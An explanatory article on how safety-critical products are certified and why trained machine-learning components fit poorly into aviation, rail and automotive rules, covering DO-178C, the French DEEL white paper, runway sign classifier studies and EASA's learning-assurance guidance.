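# Certifying Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Products: The Problem and the French Approaches

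## How critical products are certified, and which French groups work on AI

Certification is an authority's finding, based on evidence from the manufacturer, that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers, and trains and weapon systems go through comparable approvals. Over several decades, industry and authorities have agreed on ways to produce this evidence for software, which start from a written statement of what the software must do. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts a mathematical function until it fits a collection of examples, and no engineer writes down the rule that the function ends up applying. Manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as reading railway signals from camera images or detecting a runway. French companies, research institutes and public laboratories have spent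 years studying how a manufacturer could show an authority that a machine learning component is safe enough.

### The rule for a large aeroplane

Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes certification as the evaluation of an argument in which the applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to convince the authority that the system complies with the regulations. In practice, most applicants follow a published industry standard that the authority has recognised in advance as a means of compliance, but they may propose another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presents its guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the rule.

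In Europe, the central rule for aircraft systems is CS 25.1309, a paragraph in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifications for large aeroplanes. It limits how often a failure condition may occur. A failure condition is a harmful state of the aeroplane or its occupants, whether caused by broken parts, design mistakes or both. Under EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and a major one "remote".

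Engineers find out which limit applies by carrying out a functional hazard assessment before they settle the design. They list the aeroplane's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. One example is the runway overrun alerting system, which the same amendment of CS-25 requires large aeroplanes to carry. During approach and landing, this system predicts where the aeroplane will stop and warns the crew if the runway is too short. It can fail by giving no warning when the crew needs one, or by giving a false warning that prompts a needless second approach. Engineers grade each of these outcomes on a five-step scale.

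| Severity | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Much smaller margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
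| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹, and no single cause | A |

EASA explains the figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, in its guidance to the rule. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Nobody can check that ceiling until every system has been analysed, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ for each.

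Suppose 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of one particular catastrophic condition over the life of the whole fleet is 0.09. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody anticipates the event during the entire operational life of the type. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected total for the fleet would be nine. The FAA treats the numbers as orders of magnitude, accepts a result within a factor of three of the limit for the two strictest classes, and wants engineering judgement as well as calculation.

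The ban on single causes is separate from the probability calculation. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and ensure that the aeroplane survives. This is why airliners have several hydraulic circuits and several flight computers. The ban also rules out any design in which one component, machine-learned or conventional, could bring down the aeroplane.

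### Why software has a grade and no failure rate

Probabilities suit parts that wear out, such as valves. Engineers can combine the failure rates of several valves to find the chance that all of them fail on one flight. A mistake in a program, however, is there from the time it is written, and it produces the same wrong result every time the same circumstances recur. Testers can try every case on a simple device, but the FAA notes that they may be unable even to determine all the states a complex system can be in.

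Authorities therefore accept development assurance instead, which consists of planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes. The Development Assurance Level (DAL), from E up to A, sets how rigorous those activities must be. It depends on the severity of the failure condition to which the component could contribute. EASA also takes the system's architecture into account, so the maker may be able to justify a lower level for part of the system if two channels are developed independently and the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

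ARP4754A covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, which includes allocating functions to systems, assigning DALs and producing requirements for each piece of software and hardware. DO-178C, from 2011, then governs the software, and DO-254, from 2000, governs the electronic hardware. Most of the French work cited ARP4754A before it was revised, and the current edition is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the companion volume on hazard and failure analysis, appeared in the same month. EUROCAE (2023), the European standards body for aviation, published the two texts as ED-79B and ED-135.

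Following one requirement down to the code shows what DO-178C requires. For the overrun alert, the system requirement might be to warn the crew in flight if the predicted stopping point lies beyond the end of the runway. The software team refines this into a requirement a programmer can implement directly, such as "when the predicted stopping distance exceeds the remaining runway length, set the alert". The programmer implements it as a comparison of two numbers. A tester, working from the requirement without looking at the code, then prepares cases where the distance is just below the limit, where it is just above, and where a sensor sends no value.

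The team records all these links in both directions. From a requirement, an auditor can find the lines that implement it and the tests that check it. From any line of code, the auditor can find the requirement that justifies it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, single out this link from code back to requirements as a foundation of the current approach. The team also measures which parts of the program the tests exercised. If the tests never reach a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. The DAL determines how detailed this measurement must be. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

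### Certifying the process or the product

Under this scheme, the authority receives evidence that the developers carried out the prescribed activities with the prescribed rigour, and infers from it that the product is fit for service. It never receives a measured failure rate for the software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) calls this approach process-based certification and places most current standards in that class. The inference relies on decades of service experience with hand-written software, and a new technology has no such experience.

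The alternative is property-based certification, in which the maker shows, by any method, that the finished product has a fixed set of properties. The FAA began work on such a set in 2016 under the name Overarching Properties, and by 2019 it had settled on three. Intent means that the description of the intended functions is correct and complete. Correctness means that the implementation matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the description has no unacceptable effect on safety. EASA instead started from the existing standards and tried to extract what they have in common, regardless of the technology.

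Properties of this kind are attractive for machine learning because they do not assume that a programmer wrote the code. But somebody has to prove that the chosen properties together cover everything certification is meant to ensure, and Delseny and colleagues reported no consensus on a set that does. They also found both the American and the European proposals too abstract for an applicant to use without further detail. They think certification can combine the two approaches, with some properties shown directly on the product and the rest supported by the way the team worked.

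### Trains and cars

In railways, the authority relies more on an independent safety assessor, who examines the design and the maker's safety case before a new system can be approved. European rules let the applicant justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in service, or by analysing the risk explicitly. France used the comparison long before the European rules adopted it, under the name GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"), which requires a new system to leave the railway at least as safe as before. A driverless train must therefore be at least as safe as today's train with its driver.

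No authority certifies the individual equipment of a car. A new model must pass type approval, and beyond that manufacturers adopt standards voluntarily. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. During its revision between 2016 and 2018, the industry recognised that a system can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), addresses such cases. Manufacturers who follow it sort driving situations into safe and unsafe, known and unknown, and try to shrink the unsafe groups, including the situations nobody has thought of yet. In the standard's worked example, on automatic emergency braking, engineers use accident records to find how often rear-end collisions happen without the device. From that rate they calculate how many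 kilometres of driving data they need before they can call the remaining risk acceptable. This method is closer to the statistics of machine learning than anything in DO-178C.

### What a trained component is

Most of the French work concerns supervised learning, in which developers have a set of examples, each labelled with the right answer. Pagetti describes a railway case that uses the FRSign dataset. A train that ran twice a month south-east of Paris filmed the trackside signals, and people labelled the images. Reading these signals is harder than reading a road traffic light, because one common type of French signal panel has up to 18 states.

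A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters. Write *x* for an image, *u* for its correct label and *h*(*x*; *θ*) for the model's output when its parameters have the values *θ*. A loss function *ℓ* gives a penalty for each answer, small when the answer is right and large when it is badly wrong. Training is the search for parameter values that make the average penalty over the *n* examples as small as possible:

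average loss = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*h*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *uᵢ*)

The training program usually starts with random parameter values. It calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those small changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

In a neural network, the type of model behind most image recognition, the function consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer takes the results as its inputs. The weights and constants are the parameters, and an image recogniser commonly has millions of them. In the systems covered here, training ends before the product enters service, and the parameters then stay fixed. The component on board performs ordinary arithmetic and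 can give the same answer to the same image every time.

A large network can reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them, so a low loss is weak evidence that it will do well on other inputs. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between variants (more layers or fewer, for instance), and a test set kept aside until the end. Performance on the test set estimates generalisation, which is how well the model does on inputs it was not trained on. The estimate holds only for inputs that resemble the test set.

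Delseny and colleagues distinguish several sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of model may be unable to express the true relationship. The training examples are only a sample of what the component will meet. Training may also stop at parameter values that are good but not the best. All of these sources remain even when the training code is correct, so auditing it cannot remove them.

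### The French groups

Much of the aviation work comes from Toulouse, where Airbus has its headquarters. IRT Saint Exupéry is a technological research institute there, one of several that the French state set up so that companies and academic laboratories could work on the same premises. It runs DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) with IVADO, a Montreal institute for data science and AI, and CRIAQ, a Quebec consortium for aerospace research. In 2021 DEEL had a team of 60, split between Toulouse and Quebec.

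DEEL's certification workgroup first met in April 2019. According to Pagetti, it held 48 sessions in which certification specialists from different industries and AI researchers explained their fields to one another. Pagetti also says that it passes its results to the joint EUROCAE and SAE group that is drafting guidance on AI for aviation. The workgroup produced the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Its industrial members were Airbus, Safran, Thales, Apsys and Scalian from aeronautics, the national railway SNCF, the carmaker Renault and the car parts maker Continental. The defence procurement agency, DGA, also took part.

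ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is a university-based institute and DEEL's academic partner in Toulouse. It brings in mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists from local laboratories. ONERA is the national aerospace research centre. Its researchers, including Pagetti, specialise in the safety of embedded systems and have contributed to DEEL's case studies on aircraft collision avoidance.

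The other main cluster is around Paris. CEA, the Atomic Energy and Alternative Energies Commission, is a large public research body. Its software institute, CEA List, develops tools that prove properties of programs and, more recently, of neural networks. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, tests and certifies products, and has extended both activities to AI. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Paris-Saclay, specialises in digital engineering. It coordinated Confiance.ai, a state-backed programme launched in 2021 to build methods and tools for trustworthy AI in industry. Airbus, Thales, Safran and Renault were also members of the programme, as were the car-parts supplier Valeo, the shipbuilder Naval Group and the gas producer Air Liquide. Its research members included CEA and IRT Saint Exupéry.

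## Why a trained component does not fit the existing rules

For the overrun alert, a software team can reduce the system requirement to a comparison of two numbers in a few steps, and an auditor can check each step. Suppose the same team has to build a component that finds the runway in images from a nose camera. The system requirement is to detect the runway during the approach. Under DO-178C, the team should refine it into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which a programmer can turn directly into code.

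The team can easily state the high-level requirements, such as the distance at which detection must begin, the weather and light in which it must work, and the longest acceptable delay. The low-level requirements would have to specify which arrangements of pixels are a runway, regardless of whether the markings are fresh, worn, wet or half covered by snow. Nobody knows how to write that down, which is why the team wants to use machine learning. So it collects images, pays people to mark the runway in each one, and trains a neural network.

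The network's code is a generic routine that multiplies and adds, and the same code could be used to recognise cats. Its weights make it a runway detector, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) calls this the traceability issue and considers it practically impossible to link the values that training produces to particular functions of the model.

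The team might try to classify the weights as data, since DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. But the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file. This is feasible for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

Code coverage also stops being informative. In hand-written software, an unusual case, such as a sensor that sends no value, normally has its own branch, so coverage shows whether anyone tested it. A network puts every image through essentially the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. The runway team could reach nearly full coverage with a single photograph and still know almost nothing about how the detector performs in rain.

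Coverage also helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for, and training can add such behaviour. Delseny and colleagues recall a well-known classifier for telling wolves from huskies that relied on the snow in the background. A runway detector trained mostly on runways surrounded by grass could depend on the grass in the same way. It might fail at a desert airport, or mistake a straight road through a field for a runway. It would still pass every test on images like those in the training set, and no unused line of code would reveal the problem.

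### The 2021 white paper

The DEEL workgroup published the founding French analysis of these difficulties, a white paper, in March 2021. Its 28 listed contributors came from eleven organisations, including aerospace, rail and car companies, ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry and the procurement agency DGA. DGA supplied six contributors, more than any other organisation. An EASA specialist helped review the paper.

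The paper covers supervised learning that ends before the product enters service, at every level of criticality. It leaves out cybersecurity and the problems of putting a model on an on-board computer, and says little about maintenance. Its starting question is which properties a machine learning system should have in order to be certified. The workgroup settled on eight "high-level properties", which it considered necessary but not sufficient:

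- auditability: outsiders can examine how the developers built and verified the system;
- data quality: the data are free of defects and have the desired features;
- explainability: people can understand the model's behaviour;
- maintainability: developers can improve the system without breaking requirements that have not changed;
- resilience: the system continues to operate after a fault or an error;
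- robustness: the system does its job despite abnormal or unknown inputs, and gives equivalent answers to similar ones;
- specifiability: a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely;
- verifiability: someone can establish whether the implementation meets those requirements.

The workgroup used three methods to identify obstacles to these properties. It began by examining the development process for points where a human choice could introduce a fault. For example, if a developer starts training with every weight at zero, the units in a layer all receive the same corrections and never learn different functions. The workgroup examined how each fault affected the eight properties, because training was too opaque to trace the effect on the safety of the whole system, as it had hoped to do.

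It also looked for certified technologies with similar difficulties. One candidate was the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position by combining noisy measurements with a prediction from a physical model. Like a neural network, it is statistical and depends heavily on empirical data. Its use in aircraft positioning relies on DO-229, a standard for that one function. The standard prescribes the type and number of tests and draws on detailed knowledge of satellite and atmospheric errors. Following this example would mean writing a separate standard for every machine learning function.

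Commercial processors are also an imperfect precedent for trained components, although aircraft makers treat them partly as black boxes because they are so complex. Confidence in a processor comes from long and widespread use and from a falling rate of newly discovered defects. A runway detector built for one type of aircraft has no such history. Its camera can also deliver almost any image, whereas a processor accepts only a strictly defined set of instructions.

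The workgroup then started from techniques that already have good properties and asked what they can be used for. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests on the input. A reader can follow the path, and the tests can serve as low-level requirements. But the white paper lists instability among the weaknesses of trees, and it describes neural networks, rather than trees, as effective on data with as many dimensions as an image. Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks, though in 2021 the proof tools did not scale to large ones.

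### Seven challenges

These analyses led to seven challenges. Six are named after properties on the list, and the other is probabilistic assessment. Safety engineers count failures per hour, while machine learning developers count errors per image. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that makes one error per 1,000 obstacles. It fails about once in 17 hours in town, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and about once in 1,000 hours in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. This conversion assumes that the error rate on the test images holds on the road, and the statistical bound that the workgroup tried would need far more examples than anyone could collect.

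To make a conventional system resilient, designers often add a second channel, built differently, and compare the two outputs. Manufacturers tend to use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, so the second channel is likely to be another network. Both networks might miss the same pedestrian in low sun. The workgroup knew of no settled way to measure how different two networks are.

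Data quality and representativeness are easier to achieve in some fields than in others. The white paper gives the favourable example of a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which all show the same part of the body under calibrated conditions. Specialists can list what makes the images vary, such as age, genetics and body size, and sample accordingly, but nobody can write such a list for an open road. The workgroup could not agree on whether both the training and test data must be representative, or only the test data.

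The kind of explanation needed depends on who needs it. An accident investigator wants the root cause in detail and has months to find it. A driver who has to take back control within seconds needs to know what the hazard is and how to respond, and an account of the network's internal logic could slow the driver's reaction.

In the standard example of poor robustness, researchers altered a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice, and a network then classified it as an ostrich. Other researchers proposed defences, but according to the workgroup, new attacks broke each of them within weeks. A more basic problem is that a requirement to give similar images the same answer needs a measure of similarity, and no accepted measure matches human perception.

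A trained component is hard to verify because testing it on a massive scale requires an automatic source of right answers. For example, a program that could reliably detect pedestrians in pictures would itself have to use machine learning. Engineers can avoid this by simulating the scenes, because they know where they placed every pedestrian, but then they have to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

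The remaining challenge, specifiability, underlies most of the others, because engineers can verify a component only against a description of what it should do. The white paper mostly describes these problems rather than solving them. It calls itself a snapshot of unfinished work and warns that its chapter on probability may contain inaccuracies.

### Specifying what nobody can define

The FAA's three overarching properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent is hard to establish for a trained component because it depends on a complete description of the function. Delseny and colleagues try to write one for a pedestrian detector. Their dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Each definition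 replaces one word with another, and none gives a program something to measure.

The workgroup concedes that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. In conventional software it is tolerable because a programmer fills the gaps with common sense and writes down the result, which others can review. In machine learning, the concept in the requirement is much further removed from the pixels in the input, and no programmer writes down how to get from one to the other.

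The data fills the gap. Labelled images of people in wheelchairs, on crutches and half hidden behind parked cars convey what the engineers meant better than a sentence could. The white paper therefore treats the dataset as part of the specification, which should meet the usual standards for requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency. According to the paper, data may be the only way to specify some functions.

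If the dataset defines the function, a wrongly labelled image is correct by definition, and nobody can call the dataset incomplete. The team therefore still needs requirements in words, written independently of the data, so that a reviewer can compare the two. These are the same requirements that proved too vague on their own, but they are often good enough to expose a bad dataset. For example, a requirement to detect runways in fog is vague about fog, but a reviewer can see that a dataset with no foggy images fails to meet it.

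Correctness means that the implementation matches its description. The team can check this on the labelled images. For all other images, the description is a few sentences, and whether the implementation matches them is partly a matter of judgement.

Innocuity, the harmlessness of whatever the description does not require, is harder still. In a conventional program, an engineer can find a surplus function, study it and remove it, but a detector's dependence on grass is spread over many weights that also serve useful purposes. The white paper asks how developers can identify the behaviours that training has added, judge their effect on safety, and accept them into the specification or reject them. Rejecting a behaviour usually means changing the data and retraining, which may add new ones. The white paper also asks what criterion would allow developers to stop repeating this process, but does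 not propose one.

DEEL's Canadian researchers came to a similar view of the FAA's proposal. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020. They note that the three properties are hard to enforce because they lack a clear checklist of criteria, and that the approach did not seem to have spread widely. They found no existing method for certifying machine learning software.

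A team can reduce the problem by narrowing the component's task. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers train it on every runway it will encounter in operation, which they call healthy overfitting. The detector then only has to recognise runways on a known list, which a reviewer can check for completeness. Annotators follow precise instructions to mark the full extent of the visible edges, which defines the correct answer. The possible variations in light, weather and objects on the runway remain open-ended. The hazard analysis put this detector at DAL C, with an allowed failure probability of one in 10,000 approaches.

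### The standards bodies' gap analysis

The aviation industry reached its own conclusions at almost the same time as DEEL. Before drafting its guidance on machine learning, the joint SAE and EUROCAE working group, set up in 2019, reviewed the existing standards to find out why they could not be relied on. SAE published the results on 30 April as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE published them in May as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021).

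The review covers standards for software, electronic hardware and complete systems, both on board and on the ground. According to Warwick's Aviation Week article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the review concludes that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that industry will have to develop new means of compliance. The working group then began drafting one.

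Dmitriev and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, found that the statement of concerns gives little detail about individual objectives in the standards. They also said that the DEEL white paper analyses the challenges without proposing solutions. A new standard could take many years, so they asked whether any machine learning component could pass under the current rules.

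### The case for low-criticality uses

They argue that a trained component can fit the existing rules at DAL D. DO-178C sets fewer objectives at the lower levels, and according to their tables, only nine of its 43 verification objectives apply at level D. None of those nine requires checking low-level requirements or measuring code coverage.

The argument depends on the network's place in the chain of documents. Dmitriev and colleagues train the network before software development begins and give it to the software team as a finished design. It replaces the low-level requirements, an arrangement they borrow from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for software developed from models. The high-level requirements remain ordinary sentences, which people can review and test against. The traceability problem remains, but only at a layer that level D does not cover.

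Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried this out on a runway sign classifier, which finds the signs beside runways and taxiways in images from a forward-facing camera. They describe three possible uses of the same network:

| Use | Consequence of an error | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | Minor, because the pilot can still see the signs | D |
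| Warns the crew and brakes if the aeroplane passes a "do not enter" sign | More serious, but the pilot can override it | C |
| Guides an aeroplane that taxis by itself | The aeroplane may enter a runway in use | B or A |

For the DAL D version, they generated about 1,000 images of four airports with a flight simulator and kept 500. They held back 30% of these for testing and added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. When early tests fell short, they traced most failures to wrongly placed labels and to conditions with too few training images, and corrected both. The final network correctly found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test set, against a requirement of 95%. The researchers concluded that a project could meet all the DAL D objectives, though they left out steps that are the same for any software, such as installation on the target computer.

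The evidence is thin, but level D requires little more. Even a perfect score on 200 images would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5%. This is not an obstacle, because a failure with minor consequences needs no probability calculation. The result is consistent with the white paper, which accepts that a model can remain a black box where the safety assessment sets no requirements for it.

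The omitted objectives apply again at DAL C. To address this, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network. One network uses YOLOv2, is written in MATLAB and was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other, developed by a different person, uses Faster R-CNN, is written in Python and was trained on images from X-Plane. A safety monitor compares their outputs and marks the result invalid if the networks disagree about the sign's type or position. The paper argues that this protection allows each network to stay at DAL D while the system as a whole reaches DAL C.

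They also found a partial substitute for traceability. They tagged each image with the data requirements it satisfies, so a reviewer can count, for instance, 96 images with fog and 48 with snow in a set of 552. This links the requirements to the data, but nothing yet links the data to the weights.

Of the 23 level C objectives examined, the project met 14 directly. It covered four more by testing the model instead of the code on its target computer. It justified the last five only by the two-network architecture, so the case for DAL C on those objectives depends entirely on how sound the comparison between the networks is. These five include the traceability of low-level requirements and the test coverage of both requirements and code.

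That comparison is fairly loose. The monitor divides the area the two predicted boxes share by the total area they cover and accepts any result above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if they overlap by about half. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not derive it from a safety requirement. They report how far the boxes diverge but not how often both networks make the same mistake, which the monitor cannot detect.

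This may be acceptable for a warning system with an attentive pilot, but it does not extend to DAL A. The architecture lowers the level of each network by one grade. Moving from C to D removes the objectives that a network cannot meet, but a network moved from A to B still faces all of them, along with stricter coverage measurements and more independent verification.

The monitor withholds the output when the networks disagree, which is also the wrong response for the most critical use. A pilot can still read the signs through the windscreen, but an aeroplane that taxis by itself loses the information it steers by. The chosen threshold allows this in up to 5% of cases. The white paper notes that a system normally needs three channels, not two, to keep operating after one fails, and a third network would have to be different from both others.

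Shared mistakes also matter far more at this level. Two networks that each miss one sign in 1,000 would both miss the same sign once in a million if their errors were independent, and once in 1,000 if they always failed together. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the study provides no measurement from which to calculate a failure rate per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the autonomous version to future work. When a model's error rate is well above the acceptable risk, Delseny and colleagues hold that developing the model more rigorously will not help, and that the maker has to add a safeguard that is independent of the model and catches its errors.

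## The development process that European aviation bodies propose

Dmitriev and colleagues fitted a network into DO-178C by keeping it at DAL D, where the most troublesome objectives do not apply. EASA is instead writing new objectives, called learning assurance, for the part of a system produced by training. It set these out in Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The paper consists largely of numbered objectives, and for most of them it sketches an "anticipated" means of compliance, meaning evidence that EASA expects it could accept.

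EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. This part of the definition applies ordinary development assurance to training. The definition also requires the resulting component to reach a specified level of performance, to generalise and to be robust. Developers have to measure these properties on the finished model. EASA's scheme therefore combines process-based and property-based certification, a combination that Delseny and colleagues had thought possible.

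The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the authority and the applicant settle a point the rules do not cover. The British regulator, the UK CAA, starts from EASA's framework in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* because it finds the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

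A method from the French groups, such as a proof technique or a statistical test, helps an aircraft maker only if it supplies evidence for one of the objectives. Many of the anticipated means of compliance are still incomplete. EASA cites the DEEL white paper in discussing data sampling, data quality and the explanations that different people need.

### Levels of authority and limits on criticality

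EASA classifies an application by how much authority people hand over to it:

- At Level 1, a person takes every decision and carries out every action. The system helps the person to perceive the situation (1A) or to choose what to do (1B).
- At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but a person supervises it fully and can override it. The system either helps the person towards the person's own goal (2A) or works with the person towards a shared one (2B).
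- At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved at all (3B).

The three uses of the runway sign classifier fit this scale. Reading signs aloud to the pilot is Level 1, braking with a pilot who can override is Level 2, and taxiing without supervision is Level 3. Issue 2 covers only the first two levels.

The AI level is separate from the DAL, which still depends on how severe a failure would be. Both affect which objectives apply. EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning only up to DAL C, because it has little experience with the guidance and lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, the limit is DAL D. EASA does not accept components that continue to learn in service.

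EASA also does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside a machine learning component. Dmitriev and colleagues relied on such a reduction when they argued that two DAL D networks could form a DAL C sign classifier. On a plain reading of Issue 2, EASA would reject that argument and require each network to meet the DAL C objectives.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from system requirements to code, and the right side goes up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA's version for machine learning has two Vs side by side, forming a W. In the first V, engineers train a model and verify it. In the second, they turn that model into software or hardware and verify it again. Conventional parts of the system follow their own V at the same time.

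| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Subsystem requirements, the system's operating conditions | Component requirements, the ODD, data quality requirements |
| Data management | The ODD, data quality requirements, collected data | Separate training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Component requirements | Model architecture, training method, acceptance levels |
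| Training | Training and validation sets, the chosen method | A trained model and records of its training |
| Verification of the trained model | The trained model, the test set | Measured performance, a final description of the model |
| Implementation | The model description, limits of the on-board computer | An inference model, the version that runs on board |
| Verification on target and integration | The inference model, the test set, the real interfaces | Evidence that the component works in its subsystem |

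The process is iterative, and a poor result at any step can send the team back to the data or to the training settings.

EASA introduces a unit called the AI/ML constituent, which sits between the subsystem and the individual piece of software. For a runway detector, this would include the network, the routine that prepares camera images for it, and the routine that converts its output into coordinates. The development team writes requirements for the whole unit, including its safety, performance and interfaces.

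The team also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, an airliner lands by day and by night, but its makers could restrict the runway detector to daylight. The rest of the system would then have to work without it after dark. The ODD can also include parameters that matter only to the component, such as blur from a vibrating camera. The component has to monitor whether it is inside its ODD and detect inputs unlike those it was built for. Subject experts then review the chosen parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

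The later steps depend heavily on this definition, because the team checks its data and its tests against it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German aerospace centre, point out that EASA gives no further guidance on how to draw up the definition, and they propose their own method.

Later steps produce requirements that nobody can trace to a higher-level one, such as a minimum image resolution needed for training. EASA calls these derived requirements. Under Objective DA-08, the applicant must show that the safety engineers have received all of them. The safety engineers therefore see the choices that shaped the weights, although this does not link any weight to a requirement.

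In the data management stage, the team collects data across the operational design domain (ODD), has it labelled according to written instructions, cleans it and divides it into three sets. The team must be able to reproduce every operation on the data and trace each item back to its source. Reviewers check whether the sets cover the ODD (completeness) and whether conditions occur in the right proportions (representativeness).

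For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set allocated independently of the training and validation sets, which it explains as having no data point in common with them. This condition does not rule out near-duplicates. Two consecutive frames from one landing are different data points, but they show almost the same scene. A team that divided its video frames at random would meet the condition but still test the network on near copies of its training images.

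**Learning process management.** Before training, the team chooses the type of model, the loss function and the acceptable levels of performance and robustness. Under objective LM-04, one of the hardest to satisfy, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can perform in operation than it did during development.

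EASA gives a classical example from statistical learning theory. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *d* the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between the two error rates is smaller than

√{[*d* log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *N*}

More training data lowers the bound, and a more flexible model raises it. For a family of networks with a VC dimension of one million, the formula requires about 124 billion training images to bring the bound below one percentage point. EASA therefore concludes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

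EASA's interim alternative is to compute a bound from the test set, so that the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Many teams can collect that many images, but one percentage point is a coarse margin for a safety function. Both calculations also assume that the data are representative, meaning that the images come from the same distribution as those in service.

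EASA asks for the training curves and for evidence that the team can reproduce the training process. The team must also justify the model's complexity. An overly simple model makes the same errors however much data it receives, and an overly flexible one changes markedly when the sample changes. EASA allows a team to prefer a simpler model with slightly more error if it still meets the performance requirements.

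**Verification of the trained model.** The team now runs the model on the test set for the first time and passes the measured performance to the safety assessment. If the team responds to a poor result by changing the data or the training, it may have to replace the test set, because it has used that set to improve the model. Each iteration could be expensive for a component that needs images of rare weather at many airports.

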